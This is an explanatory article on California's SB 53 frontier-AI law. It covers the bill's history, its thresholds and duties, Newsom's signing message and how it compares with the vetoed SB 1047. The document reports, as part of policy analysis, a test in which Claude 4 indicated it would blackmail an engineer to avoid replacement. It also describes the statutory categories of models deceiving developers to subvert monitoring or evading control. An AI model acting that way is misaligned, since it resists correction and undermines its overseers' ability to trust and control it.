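# Governor Newsom's Signing of California's SB 53 in September 2025

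## What did Governor Newsom sign on 29 September 2025?

On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a California law about the largest general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. It requires companies that build these models to report serious safety incidents to the state and bars them from punishing certain employees who raise safety concerns. The richest of these companies must also publish how they handle the risk of a catastrophe. Companies do not need official approval to release a model. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes California as the first state to regulate the developers of such models directly.

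A year earlier to the day, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's stricter bill on the same subject.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047, and then convenes the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (the Working Group) to advise on regulation |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 28 May 2025 | The Senate passes it, 37–0 |
| 17 June 2025 | The Working Group publishes its final report |
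| 5 September 2025 | The Assembly makes the last amendments, which narrow the bill |
| 12 September 2025 | The Assembly passes it, 59–7 |
| 13 September 2025 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 29–8 |
| 23 September 2025 | The bill reaches Newsom |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs |
| 1 January 2026 | The Act takes effect |

The votes and the dates of the bill's passage come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a log of every step the bill took. The date of introduction comes from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Some accounts say the bill was introduced in February 2025, and Lima-Strong's *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025) gives both February and the earlier month. The later date is probably there because Wiener amended the bill on 27 February.

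### What a governor can do with a bill

A California governor can sign a bill, veto it by returning it with his objections, or let it become law without his signature. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. These rules are in Article IV, section 10, of the state constitution (Justia, *California Constitution*). Overrides are rare, according to CalMatters (2025).

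The governor normally has 12 days to sign or veto a bill, but he has 30 days for bills still on his desk when the Legislature breaks up at the end of the first year of its two-year session. The 2025 session ended on 13 September, so his deadline was Monday 13 October, the date given in CSAC's *Governor’s Deadline to Act on Lingering Legislation Approaches* (2025), a notice from the association of California's counties. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before the deadline, so it did not determine when he signed. The deadline did more or less determine when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, because bills in the second year of a session must be acted on by 30 September and he vetoed it the day before.

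Newsom could not edit the text at that stage. The constitution lets a governor cut spending items from a bill and approve the rest, but SB 53 contained none, so he had to accept or veto the whole bill. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told CalMatters that the governor's office had earlier helped shape the final amendments.

### Who the Act covers

Whether the law covers a company depends first on computing power and then on revenue. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, and FLOP is the usual abbreviation for a floating-point operation. Later fine-tuning,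 reinforcement learning and other material modifications count towards the total. A company that uses 8×10^25 operations for the original training run and 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning has therefore exceeded the threshold, with a total of 1.1×10^26.

Anyone who has trained a frontier model is a frontier developer. So is anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough computing power to make it a frontier model, so a company can fall under the Act before it has a product. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The definitions do not depend on where a company has its offices. Large frontier developers have heavier duties, but other frontier developers have duties too. CalMatters incorrectly reported that only companies making $500 million or more must comply.

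The Legislature named no companies, and developers often do not disclose how much computing they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that two models from Elon Musk's company xAI had passed the threshold of 10^26 operations before Newsom signed. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first in Epoch AI's data to pass it, at 4.6×10^26 operations, an estimate the institute labels high-precision. Epoch AI puts Grok-3's successor, Grok 4, at about 5×10^26. The claim that no current model meets the threshold still circulates, though it was last a fair statement in 2024. *Large-Scale AI Models*, a page Epoch AI published while SB 1047 was pending, put no model in its dataset above 10^26 operations and expected the top models to pass that mark in 2024 or 2025.

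For other companies, the estimates from 2025 are much less firm. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26 but calls the figure speculative, and its reasoning allows anything from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, so the model could fall on either side of the Act's 10^26 threshold. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4×10^25, which is below the threshold. Even a well-known "frontier" model may not meet it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's last committee hearing, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of a modern frontier model, but Epoch AI's estimate for it is 3.4×10^25, about a third of what the Act requires. The number of covered models should still grow fast. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI expected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

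The obvious weakness of such a threshold is that computing power is only a proxy for danger. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also reports critics' worry that companies will deliberately stay just under one of the law's two thresholds. The Legislature responded by requiring the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions each year from 1 January 2027 and recommend whether to update them, though changing them takes a new law.

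### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

Most of the Act hangs on two definitions. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm is large enough if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if property damage and losses come to over $1 billion. It must also result from one incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

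- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the act is a cyberattack or would, had a human committed it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense);
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The California Legislature excluded risks that come from information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful federal government activity, or from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

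The definition requires both a large enough harm and one of three kinds of conduct. It excludes a foreseeable risk that a model will help a poisoner kill ten people, because the harm is too small. It also excludes a billion-dollar loss from an ordinary software fault, because that is not one of the three kinds of conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an otherwise useful explainer, wrongly lists the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives.

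A critical safety incident is any one of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modifies or exfiltrates them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.)
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
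4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

This short list excludes the theft of a frontier model's weights if the thief hurts nobody with them. Deception by the model is the only item that can occur before anyone is harmed. Late amendments are part of the reason. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that they limited certain categories to events that actually cause harm.

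### What developers must do

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. This is the document in which the company sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It has to address ten subjects, among them:

- the thresholds by which the company judges that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it then applies;
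- its use of outside assessors;
- its security for unreleased model weights;
- its plans for responding to incidents;
- the risks of models that it uses only inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

Each company decides what to commit to in its framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company must explain how it assesses whether its models have dangerous abilities, and it violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. CalMatters therefore went too far in describing SB 53 as a law that makes companies test their models for such abilities.

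Frontier developers must publish a transparency report no later than when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to fulfil the framework. The model card or system card that many companies already issue meets the requirement if it contains all this information. Companies may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit and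 keep the full text for five years.

A model can be dangerous before its public release. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. Developers must send these summaries every three months unless they notify Cal OES in writing of another "reasonable schedule." The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

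All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This warning need not go to Cal OES, and as the Assembly committee reads the law, the developer must still file the 15-day report. Cal OES may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead. The public can also report incidents, but Cal OES need not review these reports. From January 2027, the agency must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents, with the information anonymised and aggregated.

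The Act also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers are also forbidden from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but they were removed, though the Future of Privacy Forum still lists them as protected. A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety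 from a catastrophic risk. In court, the employee has to show only that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

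Besides regulating companies, the Act provides for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, and to deliver the plan by 1 January 2027. The Governor's press release on the signing, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the consortium as established by the law. However, that section becomes operative only once the Legislature appropriates money for it, so the signing alone funded neither the plan nor the cluster.

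### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a forbidden false statement. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

Some secondary accounts give the maximum penalty as $10 million, a figure from an earlier draft. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers addressed opponents' concerns partly by cutting the maximum to $1 million, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Some accounts may also have confused SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the same subject that was awaiting the New York governor's decision when Newsom signed SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum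 reported that the RAISE Act carried fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the Attorney General cannot seek a fine under the clause. The developer's employees can still sue over retaliation.

### One model, two companies

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue last year releases a model trained with 3×10^26 operations, three times the threshold. A second company, with $100 million in revenue and no affiliates, releases an identical model.

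| | $2 billion in revenue | $100 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Publish: frontier AI framework | Yes, and follow it | No |
| Publish: transparency report | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments, results, outside evaluation and other steps under the framework | Basic facts only |
| Send to Cal OES: summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
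| Report: critical safety incidents | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The same |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, notice of rights, anonymous channel | No retaliation, notice of rights |
| Civil penalty under the Act | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

Suppose the richer company releases its model on 1 March 2026. It must have published its framework and transparency report online by then. On 10 April its engineers discover that the model, in ordinary use, has deceived them to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The company has until 25 April to tell Cal OES, but if lives are in imminent danger, it must alert a suitable authority by 11 April. If it had never published its framework and also failed to report the incident, it could face penalties of up to $2 million for the two violations, equal to 0.1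 per cent of its annual revenue.

The smaller company would have to report the same deception by the same date. Before that, it would not have to publish anything about catastrophic risk, even though its model is just as capable. If its revenue passes $500 million in 2026, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2027 and loses this lighter treatment. If a group with that much revenue buys a controlling stake in the company, the group's revenue counts as well.

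## What reasons did Newsom give for signing?

Newsom explained his decision in a signing message, a letter that a governor can send to the Legislature about a bill he has signed. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, gave four reasons in just under 400 words:

- the Act helps the state monitor, evaluate and respond to critical safety incidents;
- California's place in the industry lets it offer a model for AI policy elsewhere while no national framework exists;
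- the Working Group's report had shown him how to regulate frontier AI;
- the Act presses the federal government to adopt national standards.

About a third of the letter is about what California should do if the federal government adopts such standards. Companies had the most to gain from that passage, where Newsom made the law sound more accommodating than it is.

The Governor of California's press release links to the letter. An independent website also has the full text, which matches the opening sentence quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) and the closing lines quoted in MLex's *California AI safety law targeting large tech companies enacted by governor* (2025).

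### What a signing message can do in law

A signing message has no binding force. Micheli (2025) notes in *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages* that the state constitution mentions only veto messages. Governors write signing messages by custom, to record what they intend or want. A message may tell a state agency how to carry out the new law or ask for a follow-up bill. According to Micheli, agencies and the Legislature generally do what a governor asks. Newsom wrote few signing messages. Micheli lists 24 for the 2025 session, including 11 for Senate bills, five of which were by Wiener.

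The letter therefore could not change SB 53. Where Newsom describes a duty more broadly or narrowly than the Act does, companies must follow the Act. The letter also could not release anyone from a duty, oblige the Legislature to pass anything, or bind his successor. Newsom gave no instructions to Cal OES, which runs the reporting system. His only request is to the Legislature and concerns federal standards.

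### Incidents, a blueprint and a roadmap

Newsom begins by saying that the Act will establish "state-level oversight" of advanced AI systems and strengthen California's ability to "monitor, evaluate, and respond to" critical safety incidents. He writes that this will allow the state to act quickly to protect public safety, cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the enacted text and earlier drafts, includes a similarly worded legislative finding that timely reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively."

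The Act provides for the first two actions better than the third. A developer's report to Cal OES must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. Cal OES must review every report. Cal OES or the Attorney General can then respond by passing the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. But the Act doesn't let officials order a company to suspend, repair or withdraw a model. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that hides an incident, but the incident itself is not a violation. To do more than share information or sue over a violation of the Act, the state has to use powers it already had.

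"Quickly" is also an overstatement, except for emergencies, which require a warning within 24 hours. The ordinary deadline is 15 days, and most reportable incidents involve harm that has already occurred.

Newsom's second reason is California's position in the AI industry. He writes that the state is home to many of the world's top AI researchers and developers, and that they have created "more leading AI companies than any other region on the planet." He sees a chance for California to provide a "blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders," especially while the country lacks both a comprehensive federal AI policy and national safety standards. The Future of Privacy Forum takes this to mean a blueprint for other states, but the phrase is broader than that, and Newsom probably meant the federal government too, since he ends the letter by urging it to act.

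The number of AI companies in California helps explain why a California law would matter outside the state, and the lack of federal rules explains why a state would act at all. Newsom relies on his experts for evidence that the particular rules in SB 53 are good, since neither of these reasons shows that.

Newsom writes that "last fall" he asked leading AI experts (the Working Group, though he doesn't name it) for a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier models. He says the report gave California a "roadmap" for regulating them "prudently and proactively," and that SB 53 builds on the experts' work.

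The bill's history supports this. According to the drafts CalMatters reproduces, SB 53 began as only a statement of the Legislature's intent to create safeguards for frontier models, possibly including the Working Group's findings. Lawmakers cited the group's recommendations and report in the final text, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as an attempt to implement those recommendations.

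Newsom claims a fairly modest benefit here. He says people in California, and by extension the rest of the country, can have "greater confidence" that companies develop and deploy frontier models responsibly. He doesn't promise that the models will be safe. The Legislature was just as careful. It said it intended to create more transparency, and added that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

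### The offer to align with federal standards

Newsom acknowledges that meaningful oversight of AI safety involves "joint work with the federal government," particularly on national security. If the federal government adopts national standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill," he writes, further action will be necessary to align the two sets of rules so that businesses do not face duplicative or conflicting requirements. He encourages the Legislature to monitor federal action and ensure that alignment while "maintaining the high bar established by SB 53."

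Newsom accepts that California should align its rules with federal ones that are at least as protective, but he does not offer to do so if the federal rules are weaker. Companies would then have to comply with both, unless federal law displaced the Act.

The condition in Newsom's letter applies only to what California does by choice and does not bind Congress. Congress can override state law without the state's agreement, a power called preemption. The Legislature acknowledged this in the Act's closing provisions, under which SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Congress could therefore replace SB 53 with weaker rules.

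### How the federal route works

Newsom says that SB 53 already "fulfills this obligation" to align, because it authorises a "compliance pathway" for incident reporting. In the enacted text reproduced by CalMatters, the pathway works as follows:

1. Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. It does not have to.
2. The federal document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," those in SB 53. It must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
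3. A developer that wants to follow the federal document instead of the state's rules declares this to Cal OES.
4. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
5. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates the California Act.
6. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation, which it must do if the federal document no longer qualifies.

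Suppose Cal OES designates a federal agency's rule that requires developers to report the same incidents within ten days, with the same 24-hour limit for emergencies. A company that has opted in discovers a non-urgent incident on 1 June. It must report to the agency by 11 June and does not have to report to Cal OES. If it reports on 13 June, it has broken California law, even though the state's own 15-day limit has not passed.

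California keeps its enforcement power under this arrangement and may gain more. Federal guidance is often voluntary, but a developer that opts into a designated guidance document becomes answerable to California for following it.

However, the state could lose information, because the Act explicitly allows a designated federal rule to omit reports to California. If every developer opted in, Cal OES might learn of an incident only from federal officials or a member of the public, and its yearly report to the Legislature might have little to cover. Newsom's first reason for signing was that the Act strengthens the state's ability to monitor incidents. That reason becomes weaker as more companies use the pathway he praises, and he does not address the conflict.

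### How much of the Act the route covers

The pathway covers only incident reporting. A developer that uses it by following a designated federal rule counts as complying with section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, the incident-reporting section, but must still meet the law's other requirements. Section 22757.12 contains the duties to publish a frontier AI framework and transparency reports and to send Cal OES summaries of risk from internal use, along with the ban on misleading statements. The whistleblower protections are in the Labor Code.

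The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), calls the provision a "safe harbor" for larger developers that comply with federal rules similar to or more rigorous than SB 53's standards. This makes it sound as if the provision covers the whole Act. It also leaves out smaller frontier developers, who can use the provision too.

The effect of federal action on the Act would depend on what the action covers, how strict it is and whether it preempts state law. The first three rows below assume no preemption.

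| Federal action | Effect on SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Incident-reporting rule at least as strict as California's | Cal OES may designate it, and developers may then follow it instead |
| Rule on publishing safety frameworks at least as strict as California's | None unless the Legislature amends the Act |
| Weaker rule on either subject | None, and Newsom does not offer to align |
| Law that preempts SB 53, however weak | SB 53 does not apply to the extent of the preemption |

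OpenAI had asked for much more in an August 2025 letter to Newsom. It encouraged the state to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed up to a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, a post summarising the request, named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as one such agency and urged the state to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies."

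Newsom expressed the same concern in his letter, but the Act he signed grants little of what OpenAI requested. Cal OES cannot designate the European code, because it is not a federal document. An agreement between one company and one agency is not a law, a regulation or, on an ordinary reading, a guidance document. A separate clause says the Act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body, which might help the company if the agreement counts as a contract. But an agreement to let federal officials test a model would not normally conflict with a duty to publish a framework, so the company would still have to publish one.

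When the Department of Technology reviews each year whom the Act covers, it must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the Act's purposes. If Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^27 operations, the department might recommend the same figure, but California's threshold would stay at 10^26 until the Legislature changed it.

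Aligning the remaining duties would also take a new act of the Legislature. Lawmakers would have to amend the statute to excuse a company from publishing a framework because it had already filed one with the federal government. Newsom comes close to admitting this when he asks lawmakers to act "to the degree that additional clarification is required," but such an amendment would do more than clarify the law.

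### Pressing Washington to act

In his last paragraph, Newsom writes that California is protecting its residents now "while pressing the federal government to act on national standards." The Act itself applies no formal pressure, such as an expiry date tied to federal action that would give Congress a deadline. Any pressure has to come from California's example and from companies that would prefer one national rule to several state ones. The federal pathway adds a small incentive, because a suitable federal rule would let companies report each incident only once.

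Newsom does not mention a stronger measure against duplication in the Act. It blocks cities, counties and other local bodies from applying their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk if they adopted those rules on or after 1 January 2025. Unlike the federal pathway, this measure needs no decision by Cal OES. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among the changes that lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns.

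### What Newsom left out

In his letter to the senators, Newsom never mentions SB 1047 or his veto of it. He comes closest when he recalls asking for the experts' report "last fall," but he omits that he did so after rejecting Wiener's earlier bill. The senators knew this history, but other readers would not learn from the letter that he had turned down a bill on the same subject, or why he found this one acceptable. Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reminded its readers of the veto and noted that he had hinted at his support for SB 53 in a conversation with Bill Clinton the week before.

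He also gives no example of a harm that the Act would have prevented. The word "catastrophic" does not appear in the letter. The Legislature, by contrast, named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in its findings.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had supplied actual cases. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students using chatbots identified four pathogens that could cause a pandemic in less than an hour. In a test of Anthropic's Claude 4, the model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Neither case would have shown a harm prevented, because both took place under controlled conditions and nobody was hurt. The blackmail test would not count as a critical safety incident, because the Act excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. The committee also acknowledged that researchers still dispute the likelihood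 of widespread harm from malicious use or loss of control. The lack of an example is therefore understandable, but it leaves Newsom's case resting on what the state might need to know in future, and his letter gives no evidence of how serious the danger is.

Incident reporting is the only company duty Newsom singles out. He does not mention published frameworks, transparency reports, whistleblowers or penalties. The Assembly committee, by contrast, described transparency as the bill's means of ensuring safety.

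## Why did he veto SB 1047 in 2024 and sign SB 53 in 2025?

Newsom's signing message did not compare SB 53 with SB 1047, and the comparison is awkward for him. In 2024 he objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, missed small models that might be just as dangerous, and ignored how people would use them. SB 53 has much the same faults. The burden on developers changed far more. SB 1047 would have required them to take care to prevent catastrophic harm and pay heavily if they failed, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their plans and report incidents.

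### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version Newsom vetoed, covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Both rules applied regardless of the developer's revenue.

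SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms," which resemble the catastrophic risks in SB 53. They included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

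Before it began training a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to shut down promptly both the training and every copy of the model it controlled;
- write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and put senior staff in charge of following it;
- take reasonable care to adopt any other measures needed to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

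Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation or complying with the law.

That ban was the strictest part of the bill. A company could complete all the paperwork and still break the law by releasing a model that was too dangerous. If the Attorney General sued, a court would judge whether the company had taken reasonable care. It would consider how good the company's protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

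SB 1047 would also have imposed much more outside supervision. It would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the audit report. Each year, a developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement of compliance. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with five members appointed by the governor, would have approved regulations updating the computing threshold. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to record the identity and payment method of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down that customer's work.

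| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some fine-tuned models | Over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | In place before training, and good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | Published, with commitments that the company chooses |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
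| Release of a model that poses unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To Cal OES within 15 days, with a 24-hour warning to an authority if life is in imminent danger |
| New supervisory body | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Cluster operators | Must check certain customers | No duties |

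### Newsom's objections, applied to SB 53

Newsom (2024), in his veto message, said the central question was whether to regulate models by their cost and computing power or by their actual risks. He criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 keeps the same threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the cost test with the revenue test. Revenue is even further from what Newsom said he wanted, because it describes only the company that owns the model, while the cost of a training run gives regulators at least some information about the model itself.

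SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in one respect. It has no cost test, so it covers models that take more than 10^26 operations to train but cost less than $100 million. These models should become more common as computing gets cheaper, though small developers have only the lighter duties.

Newsom also warned that SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security," because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. That danger is real. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. SB 53 would not cover such a system, however much computing power went into it, because the Act applies only to general-purpose models. For general-purpose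 models below its computing threshold, the Act only encourages frontier developers to report incidents.

Published documents can mislead people about safety. The committee noted that companies' model cards vary widely in detail, which can make some models look safer than others when they are not. This weakens one possible defense of SB 53, that it is less likely to give people false confidence because it promises less safety than SB 1047 did.

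Newsom wrote that SB 1047 took no account of whether a system operated in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards" even to basic functions if a large system performed them. Like SB 1047, SB 53 gives a covered model's developer the same duties whether the model is used to summarise meetings or to help run a power grid. However, few people would call SB 53's standards stringent, so the Act does answer his second objection.

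Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored where a model is deployed was not a strong argument against a bill about catastrophic harm. A user can ask the same general-purpose model to summarise a meeting or to help with a weapon, so the developer's intended use is a poor guide to the worst that could happen. Rules based on deployment make more sense for harms that come from a particular use, such as biased hiring decisions.

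Of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, the one SB 53 answers best is that the bill had no empirical basis. Newsom wrote that he would not settle for a solution uninformed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities," meaning a study of where the technology was heading. He then commissioned the Working Group's report, and lawmakers drew on it for SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener never accepted that SB 1047 lacked evidence. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called the suggestion "patently absurd" and said leading AI experts had helped write the bill. He also complained that Newsom had criticised it both for going too far and for not going far enough.

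Newsom said any framework had to keep pace with the technology, and SB 1047 was arguably the better bill in this respect. Under SB 1047, the Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing threshold by regulation every year from 2027, with the Board's approval. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, but lawmakers removed that power in September. The department can at least recommend an entirely different measure, such as a model's capabilities, whereas SB 1047 fixed its $100 million cost test except for inflation adjustments. SB 53 also lets companies revise their own frameworks as they learn more, though it relies on them to do so.

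### What Newsom conceded in 2024

Newsom supported regulating AI even though he vetoed SB 1047. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He also disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in managing national security risks from AI. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to be based on evidence.

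These concessions made it easier for him to sign a bill in 2025, because he had already accepted that California should regulate frontier models. SB 53 makes large developers adopt safety protocols, as he said they must. The severe consequences he called for are harder to see, since the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

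### What the Working Group recommended

Newsom announced the new expert effort on the day of the veto. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), he asked the experts to help develop "workable guardrails" and to analyse the capabilities and risks of frontier models. Three people led the work:

- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence;
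- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace;
- Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing, data science and society at the University of California, Berkeley.

Their statements that day were as cautious as his message. Li said that governing AI required scientific evidence. Cuéllar spoke of enormous benefits and real risks, and Chayes said it was critical to nurture a "robust innovation economy" while protecting people from grave harms.

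The group released a draft in March 2025, gathered comments, and published the final version in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It advised lawmakers to "trust but verify" by using what companies know about their own models while making sure that others can check it.

Newsom had asked for an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, but the group's report was mostly a synthesis of existing research, company documents and historical cases. The group reported that experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with some evidence for each view. It called the evidence on several of the gravest risks inconclusive. It still recommended policies that would produce better evidence, and argued that lawmakers could act on modelling and reasoned prediction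 as well as on harms that had already happened. As an example, the group wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage.

This is a reasonable basis for a disclosure law, but much weaker support for claiming that science had settled which models California should regulate or how strictly.

SB 53 took up some of the group's advice and left out other parts:

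| Subject | The Working Group's advice | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Strengthen public disclosure about training data, safety, security, testing before release and effects after release | Covers safety, security and testing, but not training data or effects across the economy |
| Incident reporting | Combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, starting with a narrow set of harms | Follows this closely |
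| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of danger that break no law, and weigh whether to cover contractors | Protects some reports of danger, but only from certain employees |
| Thresholds | Match them to the policy's purpose, keep them easy to update, and avoid generic tests of developer size | Combines computing power with revenue, and provides for a yearly review |
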